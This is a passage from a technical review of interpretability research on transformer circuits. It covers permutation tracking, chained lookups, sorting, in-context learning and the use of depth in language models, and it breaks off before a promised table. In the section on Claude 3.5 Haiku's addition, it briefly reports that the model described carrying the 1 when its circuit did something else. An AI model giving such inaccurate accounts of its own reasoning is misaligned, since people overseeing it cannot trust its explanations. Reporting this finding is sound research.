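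To distinguish the algorithms, Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They changed the first permutation of a sequence and ran the model on the altered version. At one layer, they then restored the original activations from the first position up to some later one, and checked whether the original answer came back. In the scan over eight permutations, restoring two positions after layer 1 would be enough, because the last position will eventually receive the first permutation's effect by way of position 2. After layer 2, that effect has to come from position 4, so restoring three positions would not help. They also trained linear probes to read the arrangement and its parity from each layer. Each algorithm predicts a different pattern:

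| Algorithm | Positions to restore | Sequences whose arrangement a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | One more with each layer | A fixed number more with each layer |
| Fully parallel | Few at first, then the whole sequence from a certain layer on | All of them from a certain layer on |
| Scan | Twice as many with each layer | Twice as many with each layer |
| Parity, then scan | As for the scan, but after the early layers this may restore everything except the parity | As for the scan, with parity readable for all sequences early on |

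Every model that learned the task well matched one of the last two patterns, and patching and probing always identified the same one. The models that computed parity first also had some early attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. For three objects, the strongest of these heads did so at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3 per cent for the strongest head in the pure-scan models. Attention in the pure-scan models resembled a tree, but with redundant and crossing connections. Li and colleagues caution that a model using an algorithm must show the matching patterns, but that showing them does not prove the model uses the algorithm in exactly that form.

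No model showed the fully parallel pattern, even for three objects, where a fixed-depth circuit exists. Training therefore did not produce the algorithm whose depth grows most slowly. A transformer runs all its layers whichever algorithm it has learned, so using fewer of them does not directly lower the loss.

Pure-scan models generally remained accurate on longer inputs than models that computed parity first. Both kinds were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the length of the training sequences, and then accuracy dropped steeply. In the parity-first models, parity stayed correct well beyond the length at which the full answer failed, which suggests that the weak part was the scan for the remaining information. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues lengthened the training sequences in stages. All five models mastered sequences of 25 permutations, but only the two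 pure-scan models could already handle 50 when the next stage began.

Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance and little on model size. Changing only the order of the training data could switch the algorithm. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the pure scan, while those trained from scratch tended to compute parity first.

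A short intermediate task could decide which algorithm a model learned. When Li and colleagues first trained models to predict only parity, the models went on to learn the version with parity, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have favoured the pure scan. When they first trained new models to predict the next token in artificial documents of permutations with a statistical pattern, the models always learned the pure scan. Documents of random permutations had no effect, so the result depended on the pattern rather than on the additional training alone.

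### One more layer doubles the number of lookups

Doubling also appears in a task closer to language modelling. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) chain several lookups of the kind that the induction circuit performs. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one lookup gives "b". The nearest "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two lookups give "c".

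Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can follow a chain of k lookups with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down, even though doing the lookups one at a time would take k steps. The first two layers can perform a single lookup at every position at once, so each position stores where its own lookup leads. The next layer reads the result stored at that place, which gives each position the result of two lookups. Each further layer doubles the number of lookups again.

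The experiments used transformers with two to six layers, trained on sequences of 100 tokens with between 0 and 16 lookups. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of lookups a model could chain. Models with four layers handled up to four lookups, those with five handled up to eight, and those with six handled all 16. The attention patterns matched the intermediate results that the construction predicts, which is better evidence for the mechanism than accuracy alone.

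If a standard conjecture about parallel computing is correct, no transformer of moderate width could use much less depth. RNNs cannot use the doubling method efficiently. Sanford and colleagues prove that an RNN needs either at least k layers or a width that, for small k, grows almost in proportion to the length of the sequence.

### Shortcuts that are only partly right

The circuits above compute the right answer, at least up to some length. Training can also produce a shallow circuit that is often right but not always. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) trained four-layer transformers to compute a majority in stages. The task replaces each group of three bits with its majority, then repeats this on the results until one bit remains. For the nine bits 110 110 000, the group majorities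 are 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1, even though most of the nine bits are 0.

The transformers did no better than a small network given only the overall share of ones. Both reached about 80 per cent accuracy with 27 bits and about 68 per cent with 729 bits. Shuffling the input bits can change the true answer, but it left the transformers' accuracy almost unchanged, so the models were evidently not using the groups.

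Marking the groups in the input did not help, but when the researchers also trained the model to predict the result of every group, accuracy rose above 99 per cent for 27 and 81 bits. The architecture could therefore represent an accurate solution at those sizes, but training on the final answer alone had failed to find it. With 243 bits, the extra feedback raised accuracy only from 71 to 77 per cent, and with 729 bits it made almost no difference. The experiment does not show whether those larger cases need more layers or only better training.

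A model that uses a partial shortcut can also appear to perform many sequential steps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a model that runs its layers repeatedly and seemed to follow very long chains of relations between entities. Activation patching on chains of 60 relations showed that the model's answer depended mainly on the last few. The researchers then rebuilt the data so that each relation was a permutation of the entities. A permutation always maps different entities to different results, so the last few relations alone no longer determine the answer.

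A shortcut that is almost perfect on familiar data may still fail on other inputs. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on sequences with about equal numbers of zeros and ones. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones, and it was worst when the number of ones had been rare in training, as expected from a circuit that counts. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences, and randomly shifting the position numbers during training only partly fixed this. An RNN remained perfect in both tests.

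Transformers also depend more than RNNs on detailed feedback during training. When Liu and colleagues revealed the correct state at only some positions, transformers often failed to learn permutations of five objects, while an RNN was unaffected. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a more realistic setting, where the permutations are changes to variables in a program that prints its state from time to time. Transformers failed, while some RNNs with a simplified, linear update succeeded.

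### Writing out the steps

A transformer can gain depth by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so a model that writes 100 tokens makes 100 passes in a row. Researchers call the written steps a scratchpad or a chain of thought. To simulate an automaton, the model can write the state after every symbol, so that each pass only has to apply the transition rule once.

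Liu and colleagues combined a scratchpad with attention that favours recent positions. The models kept perfect accuracy on parity when the proportion of ones changed and when the sequences became longer. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track certain kinds of state in this way. How far beyond the training length the model stays accurate depends on the task's algebraic structure.

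He and colleagues tested whether the content of the written steps matters. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on products of 8 to 128 group elements. Models that wrote the running product after every element solved the task at every length. When the researchers erased those steps before the model gave its answer, accuracy fell to chance, which for A₅ is one in 60. Models trained without written steps failed once the sequence became too long for their layers, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed. Models trained to write fewer steps than there were elements did not solve the task.

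Meaningless filler tokens cannot replace the steps. The model can process them in parallel, so they add width, but they do not make one pass depend on the result of another. He and colleagues prove that a model given filler in place of its steps cannot exceed the task's ceiling.

They also erased the chains of thought of publicly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on two sets of math problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the problems need sequential computation, because nobody knows the ceiling for them. The models may also have learned to rely on written steps for problems that a single pass could solve.

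A model can pass on its intermediate results without putting them into words. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) feeds an internal vector from each position into the next. Unlike an ordinary two-layer transformer, one trained step by step with this feedback tracked permutations of five objects at every length in its training range, from 1 to 16.

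All these methods give up some of the parallelism that makes shortcuts fast. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, for hard automata, it is enough to repeat layers a number of times proportional to log T, but the number of written steps must grow faster than that. For the chained lookups, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens unless it is very wide. Each token requires a full pass through the model, and the next pass cannot begin until that token exists. A four-layer model that writes out 100 states runs 400 layers one after another, whereas a 12-layer model that has learned the scan produces all 100 in one pass.

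## What decides which circuit is learned when several fit the data?

Changing only the order of the training data could change which of two circuits the permutation-tracking models in the previous section learned. A study of sorting shows more clearly what decides which circuit is learned, because its two circuits are easy to tell apart and the researchers could make training produce either one.

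### Two circuits for sorting

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, given in random order, from smallest to largest. At each step, the model has to find the smallest input number larger than the last one it wrote. If the input is 40, 7, 23, 12 and the model has just written 12, the next number is 23. The gap is the difference between these two numbers, here 11.

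One attention layer is enough for this task, but the models had two, each with a single head and followed by an MLP. The models received no positional information, because a model that relies on absolute positions cannot handle ones it never saw in training.

After training, the researchers removed the second attention layer and left both MLPs in place. Nearly every model then either still sorted perfectly or got almost no sequence right. No model could sort without the first attention layer. The researchers call the circuits that need only the first attention layer "single-stage" and those that need both "two-stage". All the models saw the same data in the same order, so their random starting weights must have determined which circuit they learned.

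In a single-stage model, the first head attends most strongly to the next number up, but also to several larger ones, so its output blends these candidates. The MLPs and the final matrix probably extract the answer from this blend, since the model can answer correctly even when the head attends most to a wrong candidate.

In a two-stage model, which layer determines the answer depends on the gap. The first layer is enough for many of the small gaps. When the gap was 1, most two-stage models stayed perfectly accurate without the second attention layer. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced each head in turn to attend to a number of their choice and checked whether the model then wrote that number. For the first head, they changed only its direct effect on the output and left the second head's input unchanged. At gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the second head almost always changed the answer,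 while redirecting the first almost never did. At a gap of 1, redirecting either head could change it.

At intermediate gaps, the first head seems to set an upper limit for the second head's search. In one test, the model had just written 250, and the researchers moved the first head's target upwards from there. The number the second head attended to most also rose, usually stayed below the target, and levelled off at about 300. At typical gaps in unaltered runs, the second head attended most to the right number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the first.

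### Why small gaps matter

Two-stage models remained almost perfect on inputs longer than 16 numbers, and single-stage models did not. For K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap is

average gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

With numbers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 in an input of 16 numbers and 2 in an input of 128. An input that contains all 256 has only gaps of 1. A model can therefore do very well in training without handling small gaps reliably, but it has to handle them on longer inputs.

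Single-stage models already have this weakness at the training length. Gatmiry and colleagues gave models trained on sequences of 32 numbers a shuffled run of 32 consecutive numbers, which random sampling would produce about once in 10³⁹ sequences. Two-stage models made no errors, while single-stage models got 89 per cent of the numbers right. Single-stage models trained on sequences of 64 numbers, whose training data had small gaps much more often, also made no errors on runs of consecutive numbers.

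Longer inputs also add candidates. At eight times the training length, the first head of a single-stage model attended noticeably to 8.7 numbers on average, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage model.

However, in a further experiment with two heads per layer, every model was single-stage and sorted long inputs correctly. Models with just one layer and two heads also sorted them correctly. Using only one attention layer therefore does not by itself cause the failure, and the two-stage circuit's advantage applies to models with one head per layer.

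### Steering the choice

The starting weights are random, but researchers choose their typical size, or scale. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 models at each of several combinations of scales, using numbers up to 128:

| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

One possible explanation is that larger starting weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that has them develops useful structure first. If the first layer solves the task alone, little gradient remains to change the second. Supporting this, the second head of a single-stage model almost never attends to the number that the model writes next. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the gradients were not measured or altered.

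The figure of 26 per cent applies to only one setting. When both layers shared a much smaller scale, about half the models were two-stage, and at large scales almost none were. At intermediate scales, the share changed erratically. Pushing the second layer too hard made some of the models with a scale of 0.013 over-rely on it, and these did worse on long inputs than other two-stage models.

Task difficulty and model width also matter. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512. A larger vocabulary probably makes neighbouring numbers harder for one head to tell apart. Wider embeddings made two-stage models less common. With numbers up to 256, every model with 32-dimensional embeddings was two-stage, and none with 80 dimensions was. The two circuits were equally common at about 61 dimensions.

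Four-layer models had even more layers to spare. When all layers had the same scale, all 50 models relied on at least two attention layers, although one would have been enough. When the researchers halved the scale of every layer after the first, 14 of the 50 relied on the first layer alone. Those 14 failed on longer inputs, while the models that used more layers succeeded.

### Finding the minimum reverses the result

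Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer models to find the smallest of 16 numbers, this time allowing duplicates. Again, some models used one attention layer and others used both, but here the models that used only one did better on longer inputs.

Two-stage models make errors when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as inputs get longer. Single-stage models make fewer errors on those inputs but more on inputs with duplicates. Duplicates may be difficult because each copy gets its own share of attention, and attention weights grow exponentially with a head's scores. If the second-smallest number appears 20 times, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies combined only if its score exceeds theirs by more than ln 20, or about 3.

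The third task was giving change greedily, by always subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, the model should write the remainders 6, 1 and 0. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but the relationship was weaker and many models fell between the two types.

These results complicate the common ideas that training tends to find simpler solutions (simplicity bias) and that simpler solutions generalise better. If "simpler" means using fewer attention layers, training often favoured the more complex circuit, for instance with large vocabularies. By the same measure, the simpler circuit generalised worse in sorting but better in minimum-finding. In both tasks, a circuit did badly on long inputs if the cases it got wrong became more common as inputs grew longer.

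### Memorised sources and fresh estimates

Simplicity also features in explanations of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. The induction circuit is one way to do this. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the alternatives with Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. They drew a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains and trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences from them.

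For this task, a model can either retrieve, by comparing the sequence with the chains it has memorised and predicting from those that fit best, or infer the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either method can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four algorithms.

Suppose state 3 has occurred 100 times and state 7 came next in 60 of those cases. Inference from pairs gives state 7 a probability of (60 + 1) / (100 + 10) ≈ 0.55, because it adds one imaginary observation for each of the ten possible next states. Retrieval needs less evidence when the chain is familiar, but it can be badly wrong about a new chain.

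Park and colleagues ran two tests to identify which algorithm a model used. They shuffled the sequence, which harms only the algorithms that use pairs. Then they checked whether the model's predictions for a new chain were closer to the training chains than to other random chains, which would mean the model was retrieving. A weighted mixture of the four algorithms also reproduced the models' predictions almost exactly.

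With few training chains, the models used retrieval. With more than about 64, they learned to infer from pairs, and their accuracy on new chains suddenly improved. At intermediate numbers of chains, this improvement was temporary because retrieval gives a lower loss on the training chains. With further training, the models gradually returned to retrieval, and their accuracy on new chains fell again.

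The architecture and the form of the data also affected which circuit was learned. Making the embeddings four times wider raised the number of chains needed for inference from pairs to 1,024, a sixteenfold increase. Park and colleagues suggest that wider models memorise chains sooner, but note that Kirsch and colleagues had earlier found that width favours learning from context. With two states per chain instead of ten, even 2,048 chains were not enough for inference from pairs. When each token recorded a transition as well as a state, the phase of retrieval from single states disappeared, because the model no longer had to build the pairs itself.

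### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these shifts as a trade-off. They treat a model's prediction as a weighted average of two predictors, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that generalises. The weight on memorisation depends on a score:

score = γ × (training steps)^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (complexity penalty)

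An S-shaped function turns the score into a weight between 0 and 1, and a score of zero gives equal weights. The penalty reflects how much more complex the memorising predictor is, and it grows with the number of tasks because that predictor has to store them all. The researchers fit three constants to the model's behaviour: α, γ and the exponent β, which controls the size of the penalty.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ times the loss advantage is 0.1, and the penalty is 6. After 900 steps the score is 0.1 × √900 − 6 = −3, which gives memorisation a weight of about 5 per cent. The score reaches 0 after 3,600 steps and 6 after 14,400, when memorisation has almost all the weight. If more tasks doubled the penalty, the halfway point would move from 3,600 to 14,400 steps. The formula predicts that generalisation lasts disproportionately longer as tasks become more diverse, and Wurgaft and colleagues found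 this in their experiments.

The formula predicted the models' outputs very well on three tasks, including under conditions not used to fit the constants. The fitted penalty was smaller in wider models, which matches their stronger tendency to memorise.

The formula assumes the simplicity bias, so its good fit does not show where that bias comes from. It also measures complexity differently from the sorting study. Wurgaft and colleagues use the compressed size of each predictor's program and stored data. This is a description length, and it does not measure how many layers or operations a transformer needs. They call the assumed link between description length and the resources a transformer needs to implement a predictor a crucial limitation.

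### A race between circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the circuits behind all four of Park and colleagues' algorithms by replacing the value of one connection at a time with its average.

- **Inference from single states.** The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP turns the resulting frequencies into a prediction.
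- **Retrieval from single states.** The first layer computes the same average, but the MLPs combine it with the current state to look up a memorised chain.
- **Inference from pairs.** This is an induction circuit that averages the states following all earlier matches.
- **Retrieval from pairs.** The first layer encodes each neighbouring pair, the second attention layer averages these codes into one vector that identifies the chain, and the second MLP uses the vector to predict the next state.

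A patching experiment by Gibson and colleagues supports the account of the last circuit. When they replaced the averaged vector with one from another chain, the model's predictions followed that chain.

In Gibson and colleagues' models, the induction circuit appeared only with more than about 94 training chains. Close to that number, models with different starting weights either formed it early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the induction circuit and memorisation. Adding chains slows memorisation but hardly changes how long the induction circuit takes to form. Once one circuit predicts better, the network relies on it more, and the other receives less gradient. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit is learned, even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss.

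Two interventions tested the explanation. The first slowed only the induction circuit, by scaling the gradient on the attention that links each state to the one before it, and the threshold roughly doubled. The second sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain the sequence came from, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

The first experiment leaves the architecture and the data unchanged. The description lengths of the two algorithms also stay the same, so a preference for short descriptions cannot by itself explain the shift. Refitting Wurgaft and colleagues' constants might reproduce the shift, but it would not explain why the shift occurs.

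Extrapolation puts a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, though another method gives about 5,000. Between the two thresholds, the network first generalises and later returns to memorising. Above the second, it should generalise indefinitely. The second threshold seems to have a different cause from the first, and Gibson and colleagues attribute it to limited capacity. In a stripped-down version of the circuit for retrieval from pairs, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the corresponding threshold to a tenth.

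### Competing induction circuits

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derive a similar effect mathematically for models without MLPs. Their models predict a token's partner, either from memory or by finding the pair earlier in the prompt. Memory usually comes first because it needs a change along only one direction in the weights, while the induction circuit needs three. Once memory answers a query correctly, that query no longer trains the induction circuit. The share of the induction circuit's gradient that remains is

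remaining share = r + (1 − r) × v

where r is the proportion of queries about tokens too rare to memorise, and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 0.1, the share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction circuit receives about a fifth of its usual gradient. Repetition works the other way: in a long prompt, showing the relevant pair three times roughly triples the gradient. The proofs rely on idealised embeddings and partly fixed weights.

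Musat and colleagues also studied which circuit forms when several can carry out the same algorithm. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the two heads of the induction circuit can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Every version uses two heads in sequence, so none has an advantage in depth. The researchers varied two starting values and recorded which version formed.

Small changes could change which circuit the model learned, but large starting values in a circuit's own weights were not enough for the model to learn it. The version in layers 1 and 2 also needed a large starting value in a weight that belongs to the version in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the large value strengthens the version in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. The boundaries between the versions were sharp except between the two that share a first-layer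 head.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

Training order can decide whether a model learns a general circuit. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025), in *Easing Optimization Paths*, trained one-layer transformers to compute the sum, modulo 4, of the first five tokens in a 12-token sequence, where each token was a number from 0 to 3. A model trained from scratch on 2,048 examples memorised them and failed on new sequences. Another model, first trained for 3,000 epochs on the parity version of the task, with only zeros and ones, then learned the four-number version and generalised.

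In a model small enough to plot, parity training had sorted the sequences into six groups, one for each possible number of ones among the first five tokens. The model could apparently reuse this counting step. But parity training also teaches it to ignore the other seven tokens, and the experiment does not separate the two benefits. Odonnat and colleagues also found a region of high loss on the straight line between the memorising and the general weights. They think this barrier is why training from scratch gets stuck, although a curved path might avoid it.

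Most of the experiments in this section changed one setting and retrained the models. This shows that the setting affects which circuit the models learn, but usually not why. For regularisation, the evidence about why comes from the earlier work on weight decay and circuit efficiency.

| Kind of cause | Shown by intervention | Has anyone tested the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The number of chains decides between retrieval and inference; a larger vocabulary favours two-stage sorting | Yes for the lower threshold on chains, where Gibson and colleagues changed the circuits' learning speeds; no for vocabulary |
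| Architecture | Wider embeddings favour single-stage sorting and the retrieval of memorised chains | Only in part, through the capacity of a simplified memorising circuit |
| Initialisation | The relative scale of two layers decides how a model sorts; starting values decide where an induction circuit forms | No, the proposed explanations are conjectures |
| Regularisation | Weight decay changes how soon networks generalise and, in some set-ups, whether they do | In part, through measurements of circuit efficiency and reversed grokking |
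| Training order | Parity first leads to a general circuit for sums modulo 4, and to the parity-based circuit for tracking permutations | In part, since the counting step was in place before the second task began |

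## Do language models use more layers on harder problems?

The transformers in the last two sections each learned a single task. A language model learns from many kinds of text, and it runs all of its layers for every token, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a calculation. The number of layers that help work out an answer could still vary.

In a single pass, a transformer runs its layers in order, so a result that first appears in layer 20 is available only to later layers. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, a model has to find Texas in one layer and Austin in a later one. If models solve problems in stages like this, problems with more stages should use later layers.

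In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, two families of openly available language models, use more layers on harder problems. Other researchers have found staged computation, mostly in different models and with different methods.

### What the later layers do

A layer's contribution is the vector it adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of this contribution relative to the stream is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because the stream grows as layers add to it. A later layer therefore needs a larger output to have the same relative effect, and weight decay penalizes the larger weights needed to produce it.

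Layer skipping is a more direct test:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record every layer's contribution.
2. Run it again, but skip one layer by passing its input on unchanged.
3. For each later layer, compare the new contribution with the original one:

relative change = ‖original − new‖ / ‖original‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If a contribution changes from (3, 4) to (3, 1), the difference is (0, 3) and the relative change is 3/5 = 0.6. A value near zero means the later layer hardly depends on the skipped one.

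Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B had a much larger effect on later layers' computations than skipping one in the second half. The second-half layers still mattered just as much for the model's output. They seem to make separate adjustments to the prediction instead of building on one another.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top, so the second half does not seem to compute results that the model reuses later in the text. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream partway through the network. From about the middle onwards, the resulting probabilities move steadily towards the model's final ones.

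The main figures come from only ten problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, which is a small sample of one kind of problem. The researchers recorded the largest effect across tokens and prompts, however, which makes the low values more convincing. The pattern also appears in other Llama models and, less strongly, in the smaller Qwen 3 models, but Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers.

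### Difficulty and depth

Csordás and colleagues tested whether later steps of a calculation use later layers by replacing one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average, a method they call residual erasure. If the answer no longer changes, the model has already used the information from that token. If the model did the steps in order, the numbers for later steps should affect the answer until later layers. In the Llama models, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, whichever step they belonged to. Qwen 3 models used more layers, but again about as many for each step. The results were less clear for questions that required two facts.

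A second measure, the depth score, gives the average position of the layers that matter:

depth score = sum of (layer number × importance) / sum of importance

A layer's importance here is how much skipping it affects later tokens. Suppose the importances of four layers are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The score is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 10 = 2. If the importances were reversed on a harder problem, the score would rise to 3.

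Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of harder maths problems. They did the same for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain together facts about real people and places, with one hop per fact. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. But it counts only effects on later tokens, so it could miss a chain of lookups that happens entirely at the position where the model produces its answer.

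Last, they tested what a larger model does with its extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the activations in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a shallower model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer a quarter of the way through one model corresponded to a layer about a quarter of the way through the other. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more, smaller steps. The test covers only one pair of models, and a new computation that changed the vectors only slightly might not show up in the overall prediction error.

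Extra layers do help. Among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones performed better even after allowing for their width.

### Looking up facts one layer at a time

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found the expected pattern in models trained for the study. The models used the GPT-2 small architecture and learned invented facts about 500 named people, linked by 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". They also learned to answer some questions of the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The test used new combinations of the same facts.

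In a model trained on four-hop questions, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from another question whose chain differed by only one person. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in later layers. The model worked through the whole chain at the last token, where the depth score would probably miss it.

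Models needed much more data to learn longer chains. Two-hop questions took 20,000 training examples, three-hop questions ten times as many, and four-hop questions 100 times as many. The main reason is that the number of possible chains grows with each hop, so 20 relations form 400 two-hop chains but 160,000 four-hop chains. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, 20,000 examples were enough for four hops. Teaching shorter chains first also helped, cutting the data needed for four hops from 100 times the two-hop amount to five times.

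They also prove that for some sets of relations, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops, k:

number of layers ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the width of the residual stream and H the number of heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on the person the question starts from. The bound is very loose. With 16-bit precision and GPT-2 small's width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for questions with more than about 1.2 million hops. The patching shows that the model resolves later hops in later layers, but neither it nor the proof shows that a four-hop question needs several layers.

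### Recall and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the attribution graphs described earlier and also found evidence of staged computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When the model completes the sentence about Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skips the Texas step runs at the same time.

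The researchers tested the graph by suppressing the Texas features in the model and activating features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, even though the model also has a shortcut.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a less sequential way. In the method taught at school, the tens have to wait for the carry from the ones. The model instead uses two pathways in parallel:

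- One works with approximate sizes and estimates that the sum is near 92.
- The other looks up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model answers 95 by combining two results: the sum is close to 92, and it ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, which is not what its circuit did.

The lookup for 6 and 9 also appears outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this lookup with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

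The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but other features detect that a multiplication follows. Later features use the 9 to reach 27.

These examples show that staged computation occurs in a deployed model, but not how common it is. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published successful cases. They also did not test whether harder problems used later layers.

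### Answers that appear before the intermediate step

Two studies from 2026 complicated both sides of the argument. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 8B and GPT-J-6B had answered correctly. They copied an activation from the model into a second prompt, designed to make the model describe that activation, and checked which people or places the description mentioned. If models look up facts in order, the first intermediate entity should become readable before the answer does.

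The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable in Llama 3 8B. The "subject" is the name the question starts from.

| Hops | First intermediate entity, read at the subject | Answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The expected order holds for two-hop questions but reverses for four-hop questions. In GPT-J-6B, the same comparison never reverses, although at the last token itself, the answer to a four-hop question becomes readable before any of the intermediate entities.

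Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once, at several positions in the question, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant one. An answer that can be read from early activations may still have little effect on the model's output. Corrupting early activations at the last few tokens made GPT-J-6B's answers worse than corrupting the subject did, but the effect was much weaker in Llama 3 8B. The reversal is therefore clearest in Llama 3 8B, which seems to depend less on the early signal.

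Knowing the facts is also not enough for the model to answer a multi-hop question correctly. Llama 3 8B answered every component question correctly for 672 four-hop questions, but still got 397 of those four-hop questions wrong.

### Latent reasoning that skips steps

The second study concerns latent reasoning, in which a model takes extra steps before answering but passes on vectors, called "latent thoughts", instead of words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines CODI, a method that trains a single network both to write out its steps and to answer after a fixed number of latent thoughts. When using latent thoughts, the network learns to reproduce the internal state that the written steps lead to just before the answer.

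The main model had three layers and six latent thoughts. Its task was to start with a number and repeatedly multiply it by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. When the problem had two or three of these steps, every intermediate result could be read from the latent thoughts. In the two-step case, patching showed that the answer depended on these results, while the last input went almost directly to the answer position.

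With four or more hops, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. This was still true with 31 hops, and allowing 20 latent thoughts did not change it. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply, and on long problems even the last intermediate result became unreadable.

Liang and Pan explain the difference by how much of the input history a model can ignore. With a modulus of 50, multiplying either 7 or 12 by 10 gives 20, so whether the earlier value was 7 or 12 no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge values in this way, so the answer depends mostly on recent inputs. With a prime modulus, no input merges values, so the answer depends on the whole history. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a second task, where they directly controlled how many steps merged values.

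Skipping early steps can therefore be a reasonable shortcut when a task allows it. The looped model described earlier used the same property when it based its answers mainly on the last few relations. Liang and Pan's results come from very small models and one training method, so they may not apply to other kinds of latent reasoning.

### What larger and newer models do without written reasoning

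Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two much larger models with openly available weights. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has a trillion, though each uses fewer than 40 billion for any one token. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, either immediately or after meaningless filler such as a row of dots. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with it:

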